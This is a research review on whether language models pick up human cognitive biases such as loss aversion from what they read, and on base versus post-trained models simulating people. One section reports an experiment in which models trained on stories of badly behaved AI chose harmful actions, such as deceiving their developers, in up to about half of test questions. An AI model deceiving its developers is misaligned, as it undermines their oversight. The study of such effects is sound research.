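Inspecting a model's training text can show whether it contained a particular study, but not whether the study changed the model's answers. To find that out, researchers have to change only what the model reads about a bias. They can put the text in the prompt or train otherwise identical models on different text, which takes far more computation. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) put the text in the prompt and tested loss aversion, a bias whose size researchers can express as a single number.

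### Loss aversion and its coefficient

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. In the usual version of prospect theory, gaining *x* dollars has a value of *x*^ρ and losing *x* dollars has a value of −λ*x*^ρ. The exponent ρ determines how quickly extra dollars lose importance as the amounts grow, and the coefficient λ is the weight on losses relative to gains. Someone with a λ above 1 is loss averse. *Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) calls people with a λ below 1 loss tolerant.

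Consider a coin toss that costs a person $5 on heads and pays $6 on tails. The person can also decline and get nothing. For such small amounts it is reasonable to set ρ to 1, so the toss is worth

½ × 6 − ½ × λ × 5 = 3 − 2.5λ.

With λ at 1, this is the expected value, a gain of 50 cents. The person should accept if λ is below 1.2 and decline if it is above. Published estimates of the human average include both 1.96, which gives −1.90, and 1.07, which gives about +0.33, so two researchers who consult different papers could expect opposite answers from the same simulated person.

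Yechiam and Tarabeih instead inferred λ from the model's choices. Every coin toss they offered paid $6 on tails, and the possible loss rose in steps of a dollar. They divided 6 by the smallest loss the model rejected and by the largest loss it accepted, then averaged the two results. If a model accepts a possible loss of $4 and rejects $5, its λ is (6/5 + 6/4)/2, or 1.35.

| Largest loss accepted | Smallest loss rejected | λ |
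|---|---|---|
| $3 | $4 | 1.75 |
| $4 | $5 | 1.35 |
| $5 | $6 | 1.10 |
| $6 | $7 | 0.93 |

A model that follows expected value accepts a loss of $5 and rejects a loss of $7. At $6, accepting and rejecting have equal expected value, so the model scores 1.10 or 0.93 depending on how it breaks the tie. A score of 1.10 is therefore not evidence of loss aversion.

### Putting the findings in the prompt

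The experiments used GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, with 100 separate runs of each model in each condition. The first two experiments used an invented bias instead of a real one. The prompt described two currencies of exactly equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and gave four examples of people's preferences, such as preferring 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. Half the runs reversed the currencies. The model then chose between a sure amount and a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas, and so was worth 10 either way.

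When the sure amount was also 10, 37.5 percent of the runs followed the reported preference, taking the sure amount only if it came in the popular currency. When the sure amount was 5, 17 percent followed the preference, even though doing so cost half the money.

In the second experiment, the models read that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. The two currencies are equal in value, so anyone would choose the larger amount, and the choice is no evidence that people like Tenits. The models still leaned towards Tenits about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o wrote in every run that people preferred the currency they had chosen. A model that makes this inference could also misread real research, because participants' choices often depend more on the options offered than on their tastes.

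The next prompts described a made-up experiment. They gave the share of people who had accepted each of six coin-toss bets, and then offered the model the same six bets.

| Possible loss, against a gain of $6 | $2 | $3 | $4 | $5 | $6 | $7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, in the "loss averse" report | 60% | 50% | 45% | 40% | 25% | about 0% |
| Accepted, in the "gain seeking" report | about 100% | 90% | 85% | 80% | 65% | 40% |

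Some prompts described the experiment as very large, with 10,583 people, and others as very small, with 43. These are the models' average λ values.

| Report in the prompt | GPT-4o, 43 people | GPT-4o, 10,583 people | Qwen, 43 people | Qwen, 10,583 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss averse | 1.22 | 1.26 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| Gain seeking | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Both models moved towards the behavior in the report. The median person in the loss-averse report is undecided about losing $3, which implies a λ of 2, and the median person in the gain-seeking report has a λ of about 0.93. Qwen came close to both values, while GPT-4o moved only a small part of the way.

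The number of participants made almost no difference, which Yechiam and Tarabeih take as a sign of shallow copying. If 60 percent of 43 people reject a bet, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so most people in the population might accept it. With 10,583 people, the margin is about 1 point. The criticism is fair only if the model had other information to weigh against the report, because the best guess from a sample alone is the same whatever its size. Both models had presumably trained on a lot of text about how people gamble, so they had such information.

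The copying also depended on the format. In the main experiment, the models considered the bets one at a time. When GPT-4o answered all the coin-toss bets together, the reports changed its choices only where the gain equalled the loss, and copying people there did not lower the expected payoff.

### Real papers in the prompt

The last experiments used three real meta-analyses, papers that pool the results of many earlier studies. The average λ is 1.96 in one, 1.31 in one by Walasek, Mullett and Stewart, and 1.07 in one by Yechiam and Zeif. The prompt contained a paper's title and abstract, with an instruction to answer using only that information. In further runs GPT-4o received the full text, which was too long for Qwen to handle well.

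| Paper in the prompt | GPT-4o, abstract | GPT-4o, full text | Qwen, abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong loss aversion (λ = 1.96) | 1.79 | 1.52 | 1.17 |
| Almost no loss aversion (λ = 1.07) | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.05 |

Without any paper, GPT-4o's λ was 1.09 and Qwen leaned slightly towards gain seeking. GPT-4o accepted about twice as many bets after the abstract reporting almost no loss aversion as after the one reporting a lot. With the full texts, it accepted 51 percent more. For Qwen the difference was only 9 percent. The paper reporting a λ of 1.31 produced results between those of the other two.

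GPT-4o became more loss averse even though the papers present loss aversion as a bias. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that scientific papers on biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies for language models. Their data support a narrower version of that claim. A model that simply applied the abstract's coefficient (λ = 1.96) to each bet would accept a possible loss of $3, because 6/3 is more than 1.96, and reject $4, because 6/4 is less. It would score 1.75, very near GPT-4o's 1.79. So GPT-4o may have been doing what the prompt asked, since the abstract was the only information it was allowed to use. The small difference between 1.09 and 1.04 could come entirely from how the model answered the even bet, without any change in how it weighs losses.

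The prompts also asked for the model's own choices, not those of a person it was simulating. Copying a human bias is a fault in an assistant that gives financial advice, but it could be an advantage in a simulated human. Qwen's close match to the fictitious participants is roughly what a researcher would want if they had been real.

Both models date from 2024. Newer models may start with a similar λ, since *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports a value of about 1 for versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering. A text about loss aversion would then have just as much room to shift that value.

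A paper in the prompt is also a poor substitute for one in the training data, where its influence competes with that of everything else the model learned. GPT-4o very probably trained on many accounts of people weighing losses about twice as heavily as gains, yet with no paper in the prompt it chose almost exactly by expected value. Training on these accounts was apparently not enough to produce the bias until something in the prompt made it relevant. Similarly, gpt-oss-120B showed a framing effect in Bose's test only when the prompt named the study.

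### When the literature misdescribes people

A model that followed the research on loss aversion would be faithful to people only if the research described them correctly, and researchers disagree about that. The estimate of 1.96 comes from Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, who pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles. They put a 95 percent probability on the true average lying between 1.82 and 2.10. Yechiam and Zeif reanalysed the same data and got 1.07 when they kept only lotteries that had gains and losses of equal size and came in no particular order. (Yechiam co-wrote both that paper and the experiments with language models, and so has a side in this dispute.)

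The disagreement is partly about method. If every bet in a study has a positive expected value, a loss-tolerant person accepts them all, and the researcher can't tell that person from someone who weighs gains and losses equally. Chapman and colleagues cite an earlier population survey that offered 56 lotteries, none with a negative expected value. *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in FORRT's record of replications, describes how Zeif and Yechiam tried to repeat a 2020 study by Mrkva and colleagues. They found loss aversion with the original method, but none for small amounts in five studies of 2,001 people that presented gains and losses symmetrically and in random order. The record lists the outcome as mixed.

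The choice of participants matters at least as much. Chapman and colleagues offered people a coin toss that paid $10 or cost $12, an average loss of $1. In a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, 60 percent took it, compared with only 28 percent of 437 undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. Only 39 percent of the representative sample preferred a 50 percent chance of $15 to a certain $5.90, so they were not fond of gambling in general. Across surveys of 3,000 people, around half were loss tolerant.

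Before publishing, the team asked 87 experts, mostly economists, to predict the results. On average, they predicted 31 percent for the students, which was nearly right, and 30 percent for the general population, which was half the true figure. The experts knew the literature well, and most of it is based on studies of students, so they expected everybody to behave like students. A language model that learned about loss aversion from the same papers could easily make the same mistake.

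The two sets of findings can both be right. Colin Camerer co-wrote both the meta-analysis that found a λ of 1.96 and the survey that found widespread loss tolerance. The average may describe the people in published studies fairly well but the public poorly. Even if 1.96 is the correct mean, a simulation that gives everyone that λ will be wrong on many bets about people whose λ is below 1, who may be half the population.

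Comparing two bets helps to show which error a simulation is making.

| Who chooses | Lose $5 or win $6 | Lose $12 or win $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Follows expected value (λ = 1) | Accepts | Rejects |
| Follows the best-known estimate (λ = 1.96) | Rejects | Rejects |
| Loss tolerant (λ = 0.8) | Accepts | Accepts |

A hyper-rational simulation and one that caricatures the literature look the same on the second bet alone, and neither matches what most Americans do. Adding the first bet makes it possible to tell the two simulations apart.

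Persona prompts may also lead a model to reverse a real difference between groups. In Chapman and colleagues' representative samples, loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability, while those with low ability were more loss tolerant. A model that treats loss aversion as a mistake, and simulates less educated people as making more mistakes, would produce the opposite pattern.

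The dispute also affects how to score a simulation. Comparing simulated choices with the published λ will rank a model that repeats the literature above one that behaves like the public. This is one more reason to collect fresh human answers to the same bets.

### Reporting a bias and warning against it

A prompt can also warn the model against a bias, rather than describe what people do as the meta-analyses did. The evidence on such warnings is mixed. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) studied forecasts that overreact to recent changes. Telling the model to behave as a rational investor did not correct the overreaction, but a warning that named the error reduced it without removing it. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried debiasing prompts on three models. The prompts greatly reduced the tendency to choose the first option, but they lowered accuracy by 4.4 percent on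 judgment problems such as anchoring and sunk cost. Bini and colleagues' warning about errors in risky choices even made human-like answers *more* common.

A warning about a bias has to describe the error, so a model may imitate the description instead of heeding the warning. Which it does seems to depend on the bias. Experiments that measure the effect of knowing about a bias should therefore test a plain report of the finding separately from a warning.

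### Training on descriptions of behavior

Experiments on other subjects have shown that descriptions in the training text can change what a model does. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch to test whether text about badly behaved AI systems makes a model behave badly. One model trained on ordinary web text. For another, the team removed most discussion of AI. Two more trained on ordinary text plus about 1 percent of synthetic documents, which showed AI systems acting badly in difficult situations for one model and acting well for the other. The models then answered multiple-choice questions as an AI assistant, each offering an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as deceiving the assistant's developers.

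| Training text | Harmful choices, questions with related documents | Harmful choices, questions without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behavior added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behavior added | 9% | 6% |

The second column of results matters more for biases because it covers questions for which the team had written no documents. A model could not do well on them by remembering a matching story. The good examples still had a large effect on these questions, and the bad examples had none.

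The team then gave all four models the same post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on ordinary text made the harmful choice 34 percent of the time, and the model trained with good examples did so 9 percent of the time. But the model trained with additional bad examples also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. So the effect of training on a description, compared with training on ordinary text, can reverse after post-training. An experiment on biases would have to measure the models both before and after post-training.

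These documents described AI systems, and the test asked the model to act as one. Text about cognitive biases describes people, so it is closer to the material in *Social Priors*. In that paper, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) further trained copies of Qwen3-32B on documents about people who use AI chatbots. The documents came in matched sets of four that shared a task, setting and genre and differed only in the main motive they attributed to users. In one version users mostly wanted to help others, and in another they exploited others. In the two control versions, they pursued legitimate goals of their own or just wanted to finish the task. Each model trained on 12,358 documents.

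The models then played the trust game, starting with $10. A model that had read about exploitative users sent less money to a stranger than one that had read about helpful users, but both sent more than the original Qwen3-32B. Comparing only the first model with the original would have suggested that reading about exploitative users makes a model more trusting. Extra training can change behavior for reasons unrelated to the documents' message, so a control text is essential. In a repeat of the study with OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the model that had read about exploitative users did send less than the original, $1.10 compared with $2.30, and the one that had read about helpful users sent $3.40.

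The distrust applied mainly to people. After seeing a record of ten exchanges in which the other player returned very little, the Qwen model trained on exploitative users sent an average of $0.08 to a person and $7.19 to a random device with the same record. A description of what people do may therefore change how a model treats people without changing how it calculates. For biases, the equivalent would be a model that learns to make its simulated humans loss averse but still gives good financial advice itself.

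The amount a model sent did not always track the amount it predicted it would get back. When an AI user had a good record over ten exchanges, the two versions of Qwen predicted almost the same return, $14.90 and $15.20, but one sent about $8.60 and the other only $3.70. An experiment on biases should likewise ask the model both to predict people's choices and to simulate them, because training could change one without the other.

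A small amount of text may be enough, since Kumar and colleagues saw beliefs change when documents about exploitative users made up only 1 percent of the training text. But each condition needs the same amount. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), one model trained on documents about compassion and another on question-and-answer pairs with similar content. The first learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens (words or parts of words), and the second from only about 0.19 million, because training on the pairs counted only the short answers. With 27 times as much text on one side, a difference between the models would be weak evidence of which format works better.

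### The nearest existing tests

The closest causal evidence on cognitive biases themselves comes from Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They trained each of two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on two sets of instruction data. They repeated this with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples, and measured 32 biases in every model.

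Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. If the biases came from the instruction data, the reverse should have been true. On a measure of how well the models fall into groups, where 0 means the groups overlap and 1 means they are perfectly separate, grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. Neither grouping is tight, but only grouping by base model was better than chance. Older versions of Llama and Mistral showed the same pattern.

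This suggests that pretraining is the main source of the biases in those models, but it doesn't tie the biases to any particular text, because OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as in training text. Even if the text is responsible, a model could have learned a bias from millions of ordinary people making choices in stories and forum posts rather than from psychologists' accounts of it. Itzhak and colleagues leave the composition of the training text to future work. They considered training the same model on different texts but rejected this as too costly.

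Another approach is to use a model that cannot have read the literature. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on English text published before 1930. TypewriterLM, introduced in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), is about half that size, and its training text stops at 1913. Prospect theory dates from 1979, so neither model can have learned about loss aversion from it. Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1930 is not a substitute, because this does not reliably keep later knowledge out of its answers.

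Yakura and colleagues used Talkie to change how living people think about the past, not to measure its biases. They point out that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff date. Talkie is smaller than leading models, and its training text is older, narrower, and largely taken from scanned pages. If Talkie turned down the $5-or-$6 coin toss, as many students do, reading the research could not be necessary for the bias. Any other answer would not show that reading the research is necessary, because the cause might be weak arithmetic or old-fashioned training text.

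### A matched-training experiment

No published study appears to have trained matched models with and without text about cognitive biases and then compared their simulated humans with real ones. Existing work provides most of the design for such a study.

The researcher should first write new problems, including bets with unusual amounts in unfamiliar settings, and collect human answers from a fresh sample of the population that the simulation will represent. These answers stay unpublished until the models have finished training. The researcher then generates matched documents, as Kumar and colleagues did, with the same settings, genres and length in every version.

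| Version | What the documents contain | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate report | How often people made each choice, as measured | Whether correct knowledge helps |
| Exaggerated report | The same studies with the bias about twice as large | Whether the model follows the literature or people |
| Normative lesson | How to find the best choice, with nothing about what people do | The effect of trained correctness |
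| Control | The same settings, with no results and no lesson | The effect of extra training itself |

The documents should cover only some of the problems. If a model improves only on those, it has memorised answers. Leaving out one whole bias, such as sunk cost, would also help show whether reading about other biases changes how the model handles it.

Each finished model should answer every problem under three prompts. The first asks for the best choice, which tests reasoning. The second asks what percentage of people would make each choice. The third asks the model to answer as one described person, and is repeated with many different personas. The three scores should stay separate because a normative lesson might improve the first and lower the third, and an average would hide both changes.

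Suppose 60 percent of the new sample accepts a bet like the one that loses $12 or wins $10, while the control model's simulated people accept it 5 percent of the time. If training on the accurate report raises the simulated rate to about 60 percent on bets the documents did not mention, knowledge has made the simulation more faithful. If the model correctly predicts 60 percent but its simulated people still accept only about 5 percent of the time, something else in its training overrides what it learned. If nearly all of them accept, the model has turned the majority's choice into a stereotype. If the exaggerated report raises the rate well above 60 percent, the simulation will be only as accurate as the research the model learned from.

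Each version needs several training runs with different random seeds, because Itzhak and colleagues found that some biases were close to zero with one seed and much larger with another. The models also need testing before and after post-training.

The main weakness of this design is that any modern model has already read a great deal about biases, so adding documents shows only the effect of reading more. Measuring the effect of reading anything at all about biases would require removing the subject from the pretraining data, as Tice and colleagues did with text about AI. Each of their runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100 GPU, so four versions would take about 80,000. They also found that adding documents only in the final tenth of base-model training gave most of the benefit, so the version with added text needs much less compute than the one with text removed.

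Removal would also be harder to do cleanly. A filter can find the phrase "loss aversion", but it will miss a novel in which a gambler refuses a fair bet. A broader filter would start to remove lessons on probability, and that alone might make the model reason worse. Researchers could avoid this problem by using a newly discovered pattern of human error. Existing models were trained before the discovery was published, so there is nothing to remove.

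A researcher who can't train a model can still run a better version of the prompt experiment. They would give the model an accurate report, an exaggerated one or a neutral text of the same length, and ask it to answer as a particular person, without restricting it to the supplied text. Comparing its answers with newly collected human answers to the same bets would show whether a current model uses what it reads to imitate people or just repeats the number in the prompt.

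## Choosing between a base model, an assistant and a reasoning model

Developers of open models often publish a base model alongside the assistant or reasoning model they built from it, so researchers who can't train their own models can compare the two. The comparison shows mainly what post-training changed, and it also helps them choose which model to use.

### The Psych-201 comparison

For a very large comparison of this kind, Binz and colleagues asked other researchers to contribute data from behavioral experiments and assembled Psych-201, a dataset of 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments. The tasks include gambles, economic games, logic problems, memory tests and moral dilemmas. Each participant's session is one text, with the instructions, questions and responses in their original order. In one experiment, people see strings such as "seaplane" and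 "bunkpunk" and press one key for English words and another for non-words.

To score a model, the team gave it a session to read and recorded the probability it assigned to each response the person made. The score is the negative log-likelihood, so lower is better. By the fortieth response, the model has seen the previous thirty-nine and can pick up that person's habits. The models don't generate any text, so even a reasoning model has to assign probabilities without reasoning first. The test therefore measures the effect of reasoning training, but not how a model would perform if it reasoned before answering.

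The team tested three open model families, Qwen, Llama and Olmo. For each experiment, they expressed the difference between a base model and its post-trained version as Cohen's *d*, the difference in average scores divided by how much the scores vary. Instruction tuning made predictions worse by an average of 0.11, reasoning training by 0.14, and training to handle images by 0.07. By the usual rule of thumb, even a *d* of 0.2 is small, but the base model predicted better in almost every direct comparison.

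The gap between base models and assistants has grown with each generation of Qwen.

| Generation | Average loss from instruction tuning (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

The base models themselves kept getting better at predicting people. The best model overall was also a base model, Qwen2.5-72B, with an average loss of 1.557, which means it typically assigned a probability of about 21 percent to the response the person gave. That figure is hard to judge because some tasks have two possible responses and others, such as naming the first word that comes to mind, have thousands.

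Post-training reduced fidelity in every type of experiment. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* gives averages from the team's chart, with a *d* of 0.18 for language tasks, 0.12 for reasoning and 0.06 for economic games. Binz and colleagues suggest that training overwrites human heuristics, which could explain the result for reasoning. It doesn't explain the larger effect for language, since there is no correct answer to what word "ocean" brings to mind. For language, they suggest that post-training pulls the model away from its original purpose of modelling human language. If so, hyper-rationality is only part of a broader change.

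### Is the assistant just too confident?

Post-training might make models less random. In the earlier example of a guaranteed payment that 60 percent of people choose, the overconfident model had nearly twice the loss of the accurate one, although both favoured the same option. If this were its only effect, a base model and the assistant trained from it would predict a person's most likely response equally well.

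In experiments with a fixed set of options, Binz and colleagues found that the post-trained models named the person's response less often than the base models did. So post-training changed which responses the models favoured as well as how strongly they favoured them. This comparison does not measure overconfidence's share of the loss, which could still be large.

The loss is probably greater in ordinary use. The main results come from sessions in plain text, but normal chat services use the assistant's chat format, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns. When the team put the sessions into each assistant's chat format, the assistants' predictions got worse, especially Qwen3's.

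### Personal details hardly helped

The team also put a short interview before each session, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire scores where the data included them. The interview's benefit ranged from a *d* of −0.02 to 0.02 across models. It was no greater in developmental experiments, where age is known to affect behavior.

This agrees with the Columbia study, in which 14 demographic facts raised the twins' accuracy by only 0.012. But the models' input from Psych-201 also included the person's earlier responses, which may have been more informative than any demographic profile. A persona prompt is usually used without that record, so it might help more when a simulated person is answering a first question. The test also measured only how well the models predicted individuals. A varied set of persona prompts could still bring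 the overall spread of answers in a silicon sample closer to the human one, without predicting any particular person better.

### What this says about knowledge of biases

A base model and the assistant built from it have both been trained on text about the bat-and-ball problem. If exposure to that text were enough to make a model answer 5 cents, the base model would do so too, and the two would not differ in fidelity. Descriptive knowledge alone therefore can't explain the assistant's lower fidelity, though post-training may change how the model uses that knowledge.

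A formula for training with rewards shows how this could happen. Developers usually reward good answers while penalising the model for moving too far from where it started. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, give the theoretical end point of such training as

π(*x*) ∝ π₀(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*)/β),

where π₀(*x*) is the probability of answer *x* before training, π(*x*) is its probability afterwards, *r*(*x*) is the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving.

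Suppose a base model has learned the human pattern on the bat-and-ball question exactly, with 69 percent for 10 cents, 29 percent for 5 cents and 2 percent for anything else. Training gives a reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the rest. With β at 0.5, the probability of 5 cents rises to

0.29 × e² / (0.29 × e² + 0.71) ≈ 0.75,

and 10 cents falls to 24 percent. With β at 0.2, 5 cents reaches 98 percent. The favourite answer changes, as it did in the accuracy check on Psych-201. But the model hasn't forgotten how people go wrong, because 10 cents is still about 35 times as likely as all the other wrong answers together. Real training covers many questions at once and never follows the formula exactly, so this shows only that correction doesn't require forgetting.

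### Games with and without a history

Shapira and colleagues tested this idea on 120 pairs of base and post-trained models from 23 families. The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people made in games lasting several rounds. Players bargained over a sum of money or the price of an object, decided whether to trust a seller's description, or chose whether to cooperate with each other. The researchers measured the probability each model gave to a decision word such as "accept" and correlated it with what people did. They also tested the models on games played only once and on choices between gambles.

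| What the models predicted | Pairs in which the base model did better | Pairs in which the post-trained model did better |
|---|---|---|
| All games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Bargaining, price and trust games: first round only | 88 | 130 |
| The same games: later rounds | 169 | 13 |
| Games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between gambles | 28 | 62 |

The post-trained models did not do worse everywhere, as they should have if post-training had simply damaged them. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the models keep their knowledge and that post-training changes which behaviour they express. They think it shifts predictions towards what people ought to do, which helps when people behave roughly that way. In the games played once, people's choices correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The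 correlation averaged 0.41 for the post-trained models' predictions and 0.28 for the base models'. Over several rounds, people retaliate, return favours and hold grudges, and the post-trained models missed more of this behaviour than the base models did.

The gap remained when the experimenters changed the prompt, telling the models to predict what a human would do or to act as a naive, selfish or emotional player. Across ten such prompts in the bargaining and price games, the base model won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. When both models received identical text, the base model won about five times as often as it lost.

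The result for gambles and the finding that post-training makes models choose by expected value instead of as people do may both be true, although they seem to conflict. A model's correlation with people can improve even as its probabilities become too extreme, as happened when Liu and colleagues' models reasoned step by step. An assistant may therefore be better than its base model at predicting which of two gambles more people will take, but worse at predicting how many will take it. Binz and colleagues' score penalises extreme probabilities, which may be why post-trained models did worse in every domain of Psych-201.

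Another limit is that the people in the games were playing against language models, though most did not know it. They might have behaved differently against human opponents. Shapira and colleagues also had to leave out every commercial model whose developer has not released the base version.

### A benchmark where assistants win

In *SIMBENCH*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) reached a conclusion that looks like the opposite of Binz and colleagues'. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, personality tests, moral dilemmas, gambles and factual questions, with participants from more than 130 countries. Every item is a separate multiple-choice question, and the model predicts what share of a group chose each option.

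The score starts from the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. If *D*(people, model) is the distance between people's answers and the model's prediction, and *D*(people, even) is the distance between people's answers and an even split across the options, the score is

*S* = 100 × (1 − *D*(people, model) / *D*(people, even)).

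A perfect prediction scores 100 and an even split scores 0. On the bat-and-ball question, 69, 29 and 2 percent of people gave the three answers, so an even split is 0.357 away from the human answers. Three possible predictions would score as follows.

| Prediction (10 cents / 5 cents / other) | Distance from people | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% / 100% / 0% | 0.71 | −99 |
| 100% / 0% / 0% | 0.31 | 13 |
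| 60% / 35% / 5% | 0.09 | 75 |

(The benchmark itself divides by the average distance across a whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when people's own answers are evenly split.)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now well out of date, had the highest score of the 45 models, at 40.8. Ten models scored below zero. Assistants generally scored higher than base models among models with more than about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Qwen2.5-72B scored 13.3 as a base model and 27.6 as an assistant. The best base model, OLMo-2-32B, scored 15.9.

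Models did best on survey questions about opinions, with scores of up to about 60 on a set of American ones. They did worse at predicting what people would choose in gambles and in dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. On tests of manipulativeness, belief in conspiracy theories and how funny people find certain jokes, even the best models often did worse than a guess that divides responses evenly among the options. Hu and colleagues suspect that safety training makes models less likely to express such views. If they are right, safety training can make a model worse at simulating people, which is a separate problem from the model being too rational.

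Predictions also became less accurate when the prompt specified a demographic group. The score fell by 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious people are, but by only 1.2 for gender. Hu and colleagues deliberately picked questions on which groups differ, so the drop on a typical question is probably smaller.

### Does general ability help?

Larger models scored higher on SimBench, and so did more capable ones. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge and reasoning, and at 0.48 with a test of competition mathematics. Eight models are too few to be confident that broad knowledge helps a simulation and mathematical ability doesn't. The 95 percent confidence interval for the mathematics correlation runs from about −0.3 to 0.9, which overlaps with the interval for MMLU-Pro.

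The overall trend supports the prediction that models with more knowledge simulate people better, at least when a model estimates a group's answers. This doesn't mean that a more capable model is better at playing one person. Claude Opus 5.5, which is far stronger than any model in SimBench, still played economic games too selfishly in the Stanford study.

### Questions that divide people

The effect of instruction tuning depended heavily on how much people disagreed. Hu and colleagues measured disagreement by normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when answers are evenly split. For *k* options chosen by shares *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, it is

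−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ / ln *k*.

Across 13 pairs of models, instruction tuning raised scores by as much as 40 points on questions where people nearly all agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, above which tuning lowered scores.

With two options, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24, so the base model is likely to predict the split better if fewer than three quarters of people take the popular option. The choice in which 60 percent of people prefer a guaranteed payment has an entropy of 0.97, well above 0.8. The bat-and-ball question, with its three kinds of answer, has an entropy of 0.63, so an assistant might do better there. But these are averages over many kinds of question, and a famous puzzle with a correct answer could easily be an exception.

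Using a statistical analysis, Hu and colleagues estimate that instruction tuning added 6.46 points directly, probably because the models followed the task better, and took away 1.74 points by making their predictions too narrow.

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports an extreme case of such narrowing. On one survey question about which people differed substantially, GPT-4o and a version of the open model Tulu 3 each produced the same answer for every simulated respondent, whatever the persona. These two models also had the highest individual accuracy of the six compared, at 79 percent, so a researcher choosing by accuracy would have picked a model that showed no variety.

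### Why the two large studies disagree

The main reason is probably that the studies asked assistants to do different things. Binz and colleagues read every model's prediction from the probabilities of its next words. Hu and colleagues did this only for base models and had assistants write out percentages, such as 30 percent for option A and 70 percent for option B, after finding that assistants predict much better that way. SimBench therefore compares a base model that produces an answer with an assistant that estimates other people's answers. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), which compares matched pairs of models on opinion surveys, calls these tasks emulation and estimation. An assistant might correctly estimate that most people say 10 cents and still say 5 cents when it plays one of them.

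The models also had different information, since a SimBench question stands alone while a Psych-201 session includes everything the person has done so far. The pattern was the same in Shapira and colleagues' games, where post-trained models did better in the first round and base models did better once there was a history to read.

Smaller differences between the two studies also help explain why their results differ. SimBench's pairs include Qwen2.5, and Binz and colleagues found a gap of only 0.04 between base model and assistant for that generation. Log-likelihood also penalises overconfidence more than total variation distance does, because that distance cannot exceed 1. In both studies, the base model does better where people disagree most.

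### Letting the model reason first

None of this shows whether a model should reason before it answers as a person. Hu and colleagues tried it with four models.

| Model | SimBench score with little or no reasoning | Score with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.80 | 39.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.55 | 33.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.89 | 33.16 |
| o4-mini | 27.77 | 28.99 |

The changes are small and go in both directions. Hu and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning adds too much deliberation to answers that people give by rule of thumb, but they did not test this.

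In two studies, reasoning did not clearly make simulated users more like real ones. *OmniSimulator* (2026) reports that turning on the thinking mode of Qwen3 models brought little or no consistent gain in predicting what users do, because the models often wrote generic justifications instead of working out what the particular user wanted. In *What Would GPT Click* (2026), GPT-5.2 with reasoning spread its first clicks more widely than GPT-4.1 without reasoning, though still less widely than real users. Its answers to closed questions were further from people's answers than GPT-4.1's were. Because both the model and the use of reasoning changed, the study can't separate their effects.

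Reasoning can bring a model closer to people when people themselves reason fairly well. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, had 46 people play 100 rounds each of a guessing game. One of four buttons shows red 90 percent of the time and green otherwise, while the other three show red half the time. The player presses buttons 2 to 15 times and then names the odd one out. Each red makes a button 1.8 times as likely to be the odd one out, relative to an unpressed button (0.9/0.5), and each green makes it only a fifth as likely (0.1/0.5), so it takes nearly three reds to make up for one green.

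People named the right button about 61 percent of the time, and the best possible strategy would be right 67.8 percent of the time. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of what it had seen. With reasoning, models used the evidence much better, and the best model did about as well as people overall.

However, they made different mistakes. Guiomar and colleagues separated how much success players lost by pressing uninformative buttons from how much they lost by drawing the wrong conclusion.

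| Who played | Lost through poor choice of buttons | Lost through poor conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 points | 5.8 points |
| Models with extended reasoning | 5.1 points | 2.9 points |

So the reasoning models drew better conclusions than people but gathered worse evidence. Comparing only success rates would have made them look like good simulations.

### Reasoning and cooperation

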